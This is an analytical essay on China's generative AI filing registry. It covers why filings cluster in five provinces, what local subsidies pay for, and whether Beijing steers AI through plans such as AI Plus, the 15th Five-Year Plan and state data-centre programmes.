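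Less is known about Moonshot's current aims, but it is still building very large general models. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, up from one trillion for K2 a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were more capable overall. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that the company has since applied to list in Hong Kong. If the listing goes ahead, its prospectus should make it possible to apply the spending test used for MiniMax and Z.ai.

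Alibaba has also shown interest in AGI. One of its robotics job postings lists a passion for AGI as an advantage. However, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories generally use the term for AI that is "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A company can therefore pursue AGI while selling products such as shopping assistants. The finding supports Qian's doubts about a single-minded sprint towards AGI.

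### Start-ups move towards the same business

MiniMax and Z.ai used to make their money in different ways. MiniMax earned about 70% of its revenue in 2024 and 2025 from consumer products, such as the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo. Z.ai mostly installed models on customers' own computers, and its job postings list government bodies and state-owned enterprises among its target clients.

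In 2026 Z.ai and MiniMax both came to rely on selling online access to their models. These sales rose from 15% of Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025 to 87% a year later, according to 魏 (2026), in *透视大模型双雄中报*. MiniMax's equivalent category, which also includes other services for businesses, rose from 30% to 63% of its revenue.

Their recent models have also become more alike. MiniMax's M3 is for coding and agents, and Z.ai emphasised coding and cybersecurity when it released GLM-5.3 in August, according to a headline in Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). Liang told investors that coding agents were the most important work at this stage. MiniMax still builds a wider range of models than the others. In July it released H3, an open-weight video model that was downloaded more than 24 million times within a month, according to company-supplied text in Caijing's *MiniMax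 B 端收入增7倍 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍* (2026).

This change weakens the contrast Qian draws between commercial products and frontier capability. Wang Chao, the founder of a Chinese think tank, told 魏 that a company's income from API sales depends almost entirely on how capable its model is. That is probably an exaggeration, since price also matters. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, says the long-term contest is about offering more intelligence at lower cost. But API customers can easily switch models, so a start-up that depends on them has a strong commercial reason to keep up with the frontier. MiniMax spent $297 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, about two and a half times its revenue.

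Fewer companies seem able to keep up. Graylin and colleagues recall more than 100 models on show at the Shanghai conference in 2025 and report a dramatic fall by 2026. But an exhibition doesn't include every model, and the CAC's list of filed services kept growing over the same period. Both trends could be real if fewer companies are training base models while more are fine-tuning them. That would match Schaefer's forecast of a shift towards applications.

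### Customers abroad

The registry is a poor guide to companies that earn their money outside mainland China. In 2025 MiniMax earned 73% of its revenue in foreign markets, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai. In June 2026 MiniMax was advertising 16 jobs in San Francisco and others in cities including Berlin and Mexico City. Z.ai was also recruiting staff to win large American clients.

Graylin and colleagues describe foreign demand as the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories, because customers in China pay little for AI except to generate video. MiniMax's latest results only partly fit this description. 卜 reports in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* that the company still earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026. But its revenue at home grew more than fivefold in a year, from $8.6 million to $45.7 million, while its foreign revenue roughly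 tripled.

Companies that depend on foreign customers also face a political risk. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Laboratory leaders at the Shanghai conference said the government had not pressed them to stop publishing their models' weights.

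## Why do five provinces hold most of the filings?

Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu account for more than 80% of the models developed and deployed in Qian's data, and the top three for more than 60%. This is probably mainly because many of China's AI companies and engineers were already there when filing began. The local subsidies that Qian emphasises probably matter less. The filing rewards look too small to move a leading developer, but they could matter to a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model.

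### How concentrated are the filings?

Trivium China's April 2025 table of records by province gives almost the same result. The five provinces had 2,978 of the 3,739 records (79.6%), and Beijing, Guangdong and Shanghai alone had 2,411 (64.5%). The two counts overlap only partly, since most of Trivium China's records were deep synthesis filings.

The population and GDP shares below come from official statistics for 2024.

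| Province | Records, April 2025 | Share of records | Share of population | Share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing | 1,060 | 28% | 2% | 4% |
| Guangdong | 735 | 20% | 9% | 10% |
| Shanghai | 616 | 16% | 2% | 4% |
| Zhejiang | 381 | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| Jiangsu | 186 | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| All five | 2,978 | 80% | 23% | 35% |

Filings are far more concentrated than people or economic activity, especially in Beijing. Jiangsu is the exception among the top five provinces. It has about 2.2 records per million people, below the national average of 2.7, and makes the top five mainly because its population is so large.

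The full provincial table adds up to 3,726 records, 13 short of the total. Some of the missing records may belong to central state-owned enterprises. The filing numbers of PetroChina's Kunlun and State Grid's Guangming, for example, begin with the Chinese for "central enterprise" instead of a province name.

More recent figures suggest that little has changed. In January 2026 Beijing had 201 filed models and 147 registered apps, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). The city put its share at 30% of the country's filed models and 35% of the two lists combined. The CAC's totals for the end of 2025 give shares of 27% and 29%, so Beijing may have divided its new count by an older national total.

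Shanghai had 137 filed models by the end of 2025, according to the annual report of the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality. That was 18% of the national total. By 3 August 2026 it had 211, or about 20% (TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026)). Together the two cities had 45% of the filed services at the end of 2025, the same as their share of Trivium China's records that April.

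### What do companies get paid for?

Local governments pay companies for filing a model, training one, renting computing power or moving to a district. Qian gives the amounts but says little about the conditions, which matter just as much.

A company in Hangzhou that fine-tunes an open-weight model and completes the full filing can claim a one-off reward of up to 500,000 yuan (about $71,500) under the city's *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), in force since 19 August 2024. The city bases the amount on what the company spent on testing the model and related costs, and shares the cost of the reward with its districts. If two local policies cover the same thing, the company receives only the more generous payment.

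Hangzhou's much larger offer of up to 50 million yuan (about $7.1 million) has stricter conditions. The city's draft AI plan of April 2025 offers to pay towards the training costs of a base model if the developer owns the core technology, has filed the model and can show through an authoritative outside evaluation that it performs at an internationally leading level. The draft aimed for only two world-class base models in the city by 2025, so officials presumably expected few claims. Qian says the offer is for foundation models trained on at least 10 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, but the draft has no such threshold. It would also be a very low one, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

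Hangzhou released the final plan that June, according to Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025). In November the city repeated the offer to online platform companies in *杭州市支持平台经济高质量发展若干举措* (2025). A platform company whose model has completed the national filing can receive up to 50 million yuan for a general multimodal model, 5 million for a specialised one or 500,000 for another model it developed itself.

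Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its filing reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025, according to Qian. At its maximum, the new reward is ten times Hangzhou's ordinary one. Qian adds that dozens of cities in the five provinces offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing.

An earlier Xuhui policy also offered a one-off payment to AI companies that registered in the district or moved there. The payment was limited to 5% of a company's paid-in capital and capped at 5 million yuan, so a company needed at least 100 million yuan of paid-in capital to get the full amount. Companies that contributed most to the district could get another 15 million yuan, three times the current filing reward, towards offices and other set-up costs.

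Filing a model can make a company eligible for other subsidies. In Guangzhou's Haizhu District, a company with a nationally filed large language model can set up a subsidiary and claim up to 60% of the subsidiary's office rent, capped at 800,000 yuan a year, according to rules republished by Laoyaoba.

### Vouchers for computing, models and data

Compute vouchers pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them (about $84 million), according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). The full policy, *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), also provides 300 million yuan for using other companies' models and 100 million for buying training data. Model vouchers cover up to 50% of a contract and data vouchers up to 30%, each capped at 5 million yuan.

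The city normally pays up to 30% of the rent for computing power. For young and small companies, the city and the district together can pay all of it for up to a year.

In April 2026, Shanghai's economy and information technology commission issued a notice inviting four rounds of applications for that year's vouchers. A company must first rent the computing power or buy the service from a supplier it has no ties to, then submit an auditor's report and proof of payment. For computing, it also needs logs showing when each task ran and on how many chips. The application form's example is a company that rented 128 chips for 90 days and used 88% of the time it had paid for. District officials check the application and pass it to the city.

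The notice does not require applicants to have filed a model, so these vouchers reward AI work in Shanghai whether or not it leads to a filing. They are also open to the "one-person companies" that local governments have been trying to attract.

Other places set quite different limits. The table includes a draft policy for Zhongguancun Science City, a technology hub in Beijing, and the Wenzhou Municipal Government's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025). Hangzhou and Zhongguancun can raise their limits for some companies or projects.

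| Place | Largest share of the computing bill | Limit per company per year | Total budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shanghai | 30% from the city, up to 100% with district money | None stated | 600 million yuan |
| Zhongguancun (draft) | 50%, for Chinese computing power | 20 million yuan | 300 million yuan a year |
| Hangzhou | 30% | 8 million yuan | 250 million yuan a year |
| Wenzhou | 30% | 500,000 yuan | None stated |

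Hangzhou and Wenzhou are both in Zhejiang, but Hangzhou's limit is 16 times higher. This supports Qian's point that subsidies vary greatly with local resources. Both cities pay a smaller share of the bill if a company uses foreign computing technology, so they follow the same national priority even while they compete.

### Is the money enough to sway a developer?

Qian calls a reward of 1 million to 5 million yuan ($143,000 to $715,000) "substantial enough to influence where companies choose to operate". For comparison, Qian cites training costs of less than $300,000 for DeepSeek's R1 and about $535,000 for MiniMax's M1. Both figures cover only the last stage of building a model.

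DeepSeek's paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, gives a training cost of $294,000, assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour. Almost all of that is for computing, although Qian writes that the figure "discounts compute cost". It leaves out the cost of the base model, V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1. According to V3's technical report, training V3 cost $5.58 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

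MiniMax's figure is just as narrow. Its paper on M1 reports $534,700 in rent for 512 chips over three weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving rewards for good answers. The figure excludes what MiniMax had already paid to train the base model.

| A reward of 5 million yuan ($715,000) compared with | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The last stage of training R1 | 2.4 times the cost |
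| Training V3 and then R1 | 12% of the cost |
| MiniMax's computing for research and development in 2025 | Less than a day and a half of spending |

The last row uses the $142 million that MiniMax spent on this computing in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax is one of Xuhui's best-known AI companies, and it seems unlikely to choose its headquarters for a day and a half of computing. Hangzhou's 50 million yuan is more significant, since it would cover the published cost of training both V3 and R1. But DeepSeek raised about a thousand times that amount from investors in June 2026.

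Smaller companies are more likely to respond to filing rewards. Of Beijing's 201 filed models, 109 were fine-tuned versions of models that had already been filed. A flat reward of several million yuan might exceed everything a company spent on such a model. Hangzhou's ordinary filing reward leaves much less room for profit because it depends on the company's costs.

Computing subsidies probably give companies a stronger reason to stay where they are than filing rewards do, because companies can claim them year after year. If a company in Hangzhou's Shangcheng District spends 10 million yuan on Chinese computing power, the city could pay 3 million of it. Under a draft district policy, Shangcheng would match the city's payment, leaving the company to pay 4 million yuan.

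### Did the companies or the subsidies come first?

AI companies may cluster in these provinces for reasons unrelated to subsidies, such as being near universities, investors and large technology firms. Subsidies may also lead companies to do more AI work there. Or companies may do the same work as before but file it through an office in whichever district pays most, which Qian calls "geographic arbitrage". Any of these would produce the geographic pattern in the registry.

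Xuhui was ahead well before its reward reached 5 million yuan. In October 2023 it was home to three of the first eight organisations to complete the generative AI filing (Shanghai AI Lab, SenseTime and MiniMax) and had 14 of Shanghai's 21 deep synthesis filings (Sun, 2023). SenseTime and MiniMax were still among the district's seven leading AI companies in May 2025 (Xinmin Evening News, 2025).

Local wealth is also a poor predictor of filings. Jiangsu's economy is nearly three times the size of Beijing's, yet Beijing had almost six times as many records. Beijing's universities and technology companies are a more likely explanation than how much its local government can spend. The largest companies' filings account for only part of the concentration. Even if Alibaba had filed all 66 of its records in Zhejiang, they would be just 17% of the province's total.

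Subsidies are also common outside the five provinces. In Fujian, Xiamen's *厦门市进一步推动人工智能产业发展若干措施* (2025) offers a one-off 30 million yuan for new national-level AI laboratories and innovation centres. In July 2026 Wuhan, in Hubei, proposed helping developers of AI agents pay for tokens, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. Beraja and colleagues also found that government investment funds spread their money more evenly across the country than private funds did.

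Subsidies may still have an effect. The number of models filed in Shanghai rose by 54% between the end of 2025 and early August 2026, while the national total rose by about 40%. Larger rewards and vouchers could explain the difference, but so could a faster review office.

### How to test the effect of a reward

Xuhui's increase in its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan is a better test. A researcher could count the district's filings each month before and after the change, then compare them with filings in Shanghai districts that kept their rewards the same. Any effect should appear only after a delay, because the review takes two to five months. The original reward is much less useful because companies could not complete generative AI filings before 2023, so there is almost no earlier period to compare.

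If the higher reward made no difference, filings in Xuhui should follow the same trend as filings elsewhere in Shanghai. If companies only changed where they file, filings should rise in Xuhui and fall in other districts, while their engineers mostly stay where they are. If the reward led to new AI work, hiring and spending on computing should also rise in Xuhui, without a matching fall elsewhere.

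Deep synthesis filing numbers seem to begin with the official six-digit code for the filer's district. The number for IKEA's shopping assistant, for example, starts with 310104, the code for Xuhui. Numbers for generative AI services usually show only the province, so a researcher would have to look up those companies' addresses to find the district. Hangzhou would make a useful second case because its filing reward has an exact starting date.

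Other changes could distort the results. In September 2023 Xuhui opened Mosu, an AI incubator that attracted more than 60 companies working on large language models within about a year, according to Shanghai Daily's *Shanghai accelerates AI model development with professional incubation base and upgraded models*. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against AI products that broke the rules, including those without the required filing or registration. By July officials had acted against more than 14,000 products, according to Merits & Tree's digest. Some companies probably filed in 2026 because they feared losing their product. Comparing Xuhui with other districts would account for the national campaign but not for the local incubator.

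### When officials count filings

Local officials use the number of filings as evidence of success. Shanghai's science commission lists the city's 137 filed models among its achievements for 2025, and Beijing's government advertises that the city ranks first. When the same governments pay for filings, the number becomes a less reliable measure of innovation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure loses its value once people are rewarded for raising it.

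A company that wants the reward can file a lightly fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model, or split one product into several. These filings raise a district's total without adding much technology. One Shanghai district creates a similar incentive in a different registry, for blockchain services. It pays companies 100,000 yuan for each service they file, up to 500,000 yuan a year, so a company gains by filing five services instead of one.

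Filing counts understate the importance of Zhejiang, home to both Alibaba and DeepSeek. Rewards for filing also distort the counts, because they vary by district. A province with generous rewards could have more filings than one with better engineers.

Rewards may help the CAC supervise AI if they persuade companies to file products that would otherwise have stayed unregistered, since the registry would then give a more complete picture of the AI on offer. However, they can also make the registry less useful for comparing provinces.

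Hangzhou has tried to reward quality too. Its largest subsidy requires an outside evaluation, and it gives up to ten developers a year between 200,000 and 1 million yuan for models that do well on downloads, performance rankings and contributions to the open-source community. Companies can also game downloads and rankings, but probably less easily than they can file another copy of Qwen.

### Warnings against duplication

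China's leaders have criticised local governments for all backing the same industries. In July 2025, at a conference on urban policy, Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. In August, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, said the government would prevent disorderly competition in AI and encourage regions to build on their own strengths.

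Local governments kept offering subsidies after these warnings. Hangzhou published measures for platform companies in November 2025, Shanghai issued a new round of vouchers in April 2026, and Wuhan released a draft in July 2026. These governments may not have seen a contradiction, because the central government also wants AI to spread quickly. That same July, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for the AI Plus plan to go further. A local official could reasonably conclude that doing nothing about AI was riskier than copying a neighbour's policies.

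Duplication is hard to avoid even within one city. In its draft plan of April 2025, Hangzhou told its districts to specialise according to their strengths, but it named "intelligent computing" as a priority for four of them.

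## Do the filings show that China has no central plan for AI?

The filings are good evidence against a central plan in which officials decide which organisation builds which model, but almost no evidence against a looser one in which Beijing sets goals and supplies computing power, electricity and money while companies compete. The central government's AI plans since August 2025 are mostly of the looser kind, and very little of what they fund would appear in the registry.

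### What would each account predict?

"Central plan" can mean several things, so it helps to compare three accounts of the state's role. Under central planning, the state tells particular organisations what to do and how much to produce, as China's planners once did for steel. Under state steering, the state sets goals and supplies inputs, but companies choose their own products and compete for customers. In a free-for-all, companies respond only to customers, investors and rivals.

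| Finding in the registry | Central planning | State steering | Free-for-all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private companies file most models | Only if planners give the work to private companies | Yes | Yes |
| Products vary, and many overlap | Variety yes, overlap no | Yes | Yes |
| Five provinces hold most filings | Only if planners chose those provinces | Yes | Yes |

The overlap among the filed tools is stronger evidence against central planning than private ownership is, because planners can give work to private companies. They would have little reason, though, to order 971 tools with "large model" in their names, or to have all four large technology companies build both virtual humans and health tools.

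Low AI prices are consistent with both state steering and unplanned competition. A reader who commented on Qian's article wrote that DeepSeek charges 90% to 95% less than Western developers, and argued that some Chinese prices do not cover the cost of the chips. Planners usually try to prevent price wars, so such low prices could suggest that there is no central plan. But cheap electricity and subsidised computing also help companies to cut prices.

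The variety of the filings doesn't show which of those two accounts is right either, because the central government asked for variety. Its AI Plus plan, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), covers six fields, from scientific research to public services, and promotes AI for shopping, companionship and health. A company that filed a shopping assistant may have been responding to its customers, the plan or both. Most of Qian's records are older than the plan, but *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) dates Beijing's promotion of the idea to the government's 2024 work report.

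The map of filings is even less informative, since it shows where companies file models, not where the computers are. Inner Mongolia matters a great deal to the national computing programme but had only five of the 3,739 records in April 2025. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence there and had together invested more than 200 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

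The dates of the filings could be more useful than the totals. If the central government steers companies, filings in a field should rise after the government promotes it. The record surge in November and December 2025 came two to four months after AI Plus, about as long as a review takes, but it may have had other causes. A researcher could test this better by sorting the new entries by sector and checking whether the fields AI Plus names grew faster than the rest.

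### AI Plus

On 26 August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, released AI Plus, a plan addressed to provincial governments and central ministries. The plan therefore obliges officials to act but gives companies no production quotas.

The best-known targets concern AI agents and "new generation" smart devices. The State Council wants their "penetration rate" to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it does not define the rate alongside the targets. Its examples of such devices include AI phones, connected cars and smart home equipment. Much of the progress towards the targets could therefore come from people replacing their old phones, without any official action.

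The State Council calls for more public funding, "patient capital" and government purchasing, but doesn't specify an amount. It also asks for better ways to evaluate state investments in AI and manage their risks, which suggests that it expects some to fail.

The National Development and Reform Commission says AI's overall penetration rate in key industries has passed 80%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). This does not show that China has beaten its 2027 target, which is for devices and agents rather than industries. A factory that uses AI for one small task might also count towards the 80%.

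The pilot bases are easier to verify. The State Council asked for national centres where companies can test AI for a particular industry, and more than 30 now exist. In Jinan, for example, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building one for industrial software, with 20 demonstration projects.

A month before the State Council released the plan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) called AI Plus "a policy meme", meaning a slogan that helped officials gather resources but gave no ministry a defined job. That description is now partly out of date, because the August document added targets and ministries have since written plans for single sectors. The manufacturing plan includes choosing 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" for other companies to imitate, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. This is more direct involvement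 than a slogan, but less than telling companies what to produce.

### The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030

China's legislature passed the country's 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026, with a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other technologies, as MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports. The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, from 2021.

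The plan binds government bodies throughout the country. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison with the United States by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, explains that under a new law on development planning, local governments must make arrangements that follow the plan, fiscal and industrial policy must be consistent with it, and central funds go first to its major projects. The law therefore gives Beijing influence over local budgets that can't be seen in the registry.

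In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short responses by specialists, Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, points out that the plan devotes a chapter to making companies the main force in innovation. Leading companies are to have "greater autonomy" over technical methods, partners and spending, even on state-funded projects. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in the same collection that China's five-year plans gave up detailed planning long ago and now offer "high-level guidance".

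That autonomy has political limits. The plan's final part opens with a chapter on strengthening the "centralized and unified leadership" of the Communist Party's Central Committee, according to the contents list in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Murphy also finds that the plan lacks detail. For instance, it promises companies more scientific data from state projects without specifying which companies will get it.

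Much of the money comes through banks. Triolo reports that some large banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30%, and that loans to small and medium-sized technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. According to Jernite and colleagues, AI companies that take out a bank loan to replace equipment can get an interest subsidy of 1.5% of the principal. The state steers by making credit cheaper for the whole sector, but it leaves much of the choice of borrowers to banks, which still have to judge which companies can repay.

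Regulation can steer companies too. Angela Huyue Zhang notes in DigiChina that driverless cars can't leave the laboratory until the government changes the traffic rules. Chinese officials opened trial zones and wrote rules on insurance and liability, and by March 2026 robotaxis had spread to more than 20 cities. The state had a large say in where and how soon the cars could run, though it did not design them.

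### Data centres in the west

The central government directs data centres much more strongly than it directs models. The East Data, West Computing programme, which began in 2022, sends computing work from the crowded east to western regions with cheap land and electricity. Yu lists hubs in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, with long-distance power lines and data links connecting the regions.

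Beijing tightened control of the data-centre programme because local governments had wasted money. They raced to meet their targets, often building without checking whether the power grid could cope or anyone needed the computing. Kendra Schaefer writes in DigiChina that the Five-Year Plan's call for "orderly construction" "reasserts central planning authority over where capacity gets built". A year earlier, she had looked at the model filings and seen a "chaotic, all-out scramble". The two judgements are compatible because one is about data centres and the other is about models.

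Central control seems to work partly through permits. Jernite and colleagues write that the central government shortens administrative reviews for data centres in the places it prefers. A company can presumably still build elsewhere if it accepts a longer review.

By the end of June 2026, China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity, 177% more than a year earlier. (One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) It also had more than 70 data links between computing hubs and the regions that use them. A plan that the industry ministry published in September would raise capacity to 9,800 exaflops by 2030, about four and a half times the June figure, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Investment under the plan would total 3.8 trillion yuan, but that covers information infrastructure of all kinds.

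A more specific plan was still a draft in June 2026. Under the draft, about 2 trillion yuan would go to a national network of data centres over five years, according to *China plans $295bn state-directed AI buildout* (Capacity, 2026) and *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). State companies, including China Mobile and China Telecom, would run most of them. Private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would continue to pay for their own data centres.

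It is harder to tell how well the capacity is used. The industry ministry puts the national utilisation rate at 71.4%, according to Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026). Some spare capacity is normal, and a national average can hide a surplus in one province and a shortage in another. Kong and Li, at the National University of Singapore, still list overcapacity as a risk.

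### Chinese chips

The government wants AI to run on Chinese chips, and mostly pays companies to use them instead of ordering them to. Writing in DigiChina, Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management describes the main incentives. The finance ministry has proposed that officials comparing bids treat Chinese products as 20% cheaper than they are. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half.

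State-linked buyers are under more pressure. Yu writes that procurement mandates and informal guidance push their clouds and data centres away from Nvidia, which guarantees Chinese chipmakers a minimum level of demand. The draft data centre plan would require at least 80% of the technology to come from local suppliers such as Huawei.

Developers have responded to the policy. Z.ai adapted its GLM models to Chinese chips before the Five-Year Plan was final, because large public contracts effectively required it, according to Sun. Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of chips of its own design. But Yu finds that imported chips still dominate the most demanding work. The policy has created a market for Chinese chips, but they are not yet good or plentiful enough to replace foreign ones.

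None of this affects the count of filings, because Z.ai's model takes up one row in the registry whether it runs on Nvidia's or Huawei's chips.

### Orders to state companies

State-owned enterprises come closest to central planning, because the government owns them and can instruct them. In February 2026, SASAC called on those owned by the central government to invest more in computing power and to plan it together with electricity supply. The companies pay from their own budgets or borrow. China Mobile has contracted for more than seven gigawatts of AI data centres, according to China Daily.

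They have also pooled data. According to Science and Technology Daily, four groups of companies, in energy, transport, finance and low-carbon technology, have assembled more than 1,000 datasets for training AI. The figure comes from SASAC and doesn't show how many developers use the data.

Even here, the published instructions mostly cover how much to invest and where to apply AI, and they leave the design of the models to the companies. The registry includes only a little of this activity, such as China Mobile's model filings, and doesn't cover data centres.

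### How do other analysts read it?

Yu and Qian use different terms but describe similar systems. Yu borrows an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show", and calls this arrangement "managed pluralism". The stage consists of energy, computing, chips and trained people, and Yu also describes local governments competing to attract companies. Qian's hybrid model includes the same elements. The main difference is that Qian starts with the part of the sector where companies are most visible, while Yu starts with the inputs, where the state dominates.

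Yu's account explains why so many companies can compete. Chinese universities and schools train AI specialists under national policy, and the country has twice the generating capacity of the United States. It is less clear how much these conditions contributed to the best models. DeepSeek built R1 with money from a hedge fund, and Yu says imported chips still handle the hardest work. The state can reasonably claim credit for the engineers and the electricity, but much less for the decision to build R1.

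Jernite and colleagues go further than Yu and dispute the assumption that a decentralised industry must be unplanned. They find that Beijing has coordinated AI more actively than Washington has, and they think this is because the Chinese industry is spread among more companies. Since the start of 2025, 15 Chinese organisations have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters, compared with four American ones. The US government can influence much of its industry through a few giant companies, while the Chinese government has to coordinate many more.

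If they are right, we should expect a coordinated sector to have a registry full of private companies, so Qian's count can't be used against coordination. The argument is good, although the 15-to-4 comparison leaves out American developers that keep their largest models private. Their account also relies heavily on laws and policy documents, which are better evidence of what Beijing intends than of what local officials do. For example, they write that local governments adapt central rules instead of making new proposals, but some cities kept subsidising AI after Xi Jinping had questioned whether every province needed it.

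Xinhua, the state news agency, calls the sector "locally tailored but nationally coordinated". It says Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong lead in technology, Anhui makes chips, Hubei makes optical equipment, and Xinjiang and Guizhou supply clean energy for computing. But Xinhua has an interest in making this pattern look intentional, and many of these specialities follow from geography or older industries and would probably exist without a planner. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong have also all made "global AI competitiveness" a goal of their own five-year plans, which looks more like rivalry than a division of labour.

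Singer and Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, raise a different problem for Qian when they question whether the present arrangement will last. They argue that Chinese leaders loosen control over technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. After 2017 the government spent freely and regulated little. From 2020, confident in Chinese facial recognition and other AI, it cracked down on its technology companies. ChatGPT then showed how far behind China was. The economy was also weak, and the government softened its draft rules for generative AI after companies and scholars objected.

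About half of the fully filed services in Qian's period had completed the process by the end of 2024, while this looser phase lasted. Private companies' leadership may therefore depend on permission that Beijing can withdraw. After DeepSeek released R1, provincial officials reportedly began screening its potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees handed in their passports.

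The theory has been hard to test since then. Singer and Sheehan noted that in 2025 technological confidence and economic weakness were pulling policy in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. The registry does not settle the matter. Approvals have sped up, but that could mean either that the CAC is relaxing or that it has become confident in its ability to control what chatbots produce. Three completed phases are also a poor basis for predicting the next crackdown, though they are a reason not to assume that the present balance is permanent.

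Of these readings, state steering with strong local competition fits the evidence best. It explains both the crowded registry and the planned data centres, whereas neither central planning nor a free-for-all explains both. It is also close to what Qian wrote in the body of the article. The filings alone could not have established it, because the evidence of state steering comes from budgets, laws and power lines.

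### Does a race need a central plan?

Companies can race without a central plan, and American ones are widely thought to be doing so. The lack of central coordination in China, which Qian uses to question the idea of a US-China AI race, therefore doesn't rule one out. Moonshot and DeepSeek compete with American laboratories on capability whether or not the central government has told them to. If anything, domestic competition gives each Chinese developer another reason to move quickly.

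The filings do weaken the belief that the whole country is working together towards AGI, and the official plans weaken it further. The Five-Year Plan contains only a modest call to explore "development pathways" towards general-purpose AI, and the government's 2026 work report does not mention AGI, as Johanna Costigan writes in DigiChina. In AI Plus, the State Council supports exploring several technical approaches to AI rather than just one. Costigan concludes that companies may pursue AGI but know that it should not become the country's only approach.

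Several analysts therefore still describe a race, but with a different goal. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that China seeks dominance by getting the world to use its cheap, open-weight models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference to constraints on the industry as well as Beijing's policy. These accounts fit the varied products in the registry. They also make the competition sound just as serious, since a country could lead on capability and still lose the contest for users.

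The two governments' language is more alike than this contrast implies. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute points out in DigiChina that the American AI plan aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, while the Chinese plan refers to winning "the strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. Both governments want to speed up AI and differ mainly in method, with Washington removing rules and Beijing also building infrastructure.

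The state directs AI development in China, but it plans to spend less than American companies. The draft data centre plan comes to $295 billion over five years, whereas American companies including Meta and Microsoft set aside $725 billion for AI in 2026 alone, according to Capacity. Data centres cost less in China, and the draft excludes private Chinese spending, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest. Still, how well Beijing spends the money is probably a greater concern than the size of the plan.

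Decentralisation also does not mean that the state lacks the power to stop companies. Officials can refuse to approve a product for release, keep a company's engineers from travelling or block its exports, even if they played no part in choosing what it built. On 17 July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China would promote its open-source models abroad and help other countries to develop AI. Yet regulators were reportedly discussing tighter export controls on advanced models at about the same time (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). If the controls go ahead, Beijing will decide which foreigners can use models that private companies built and filed.
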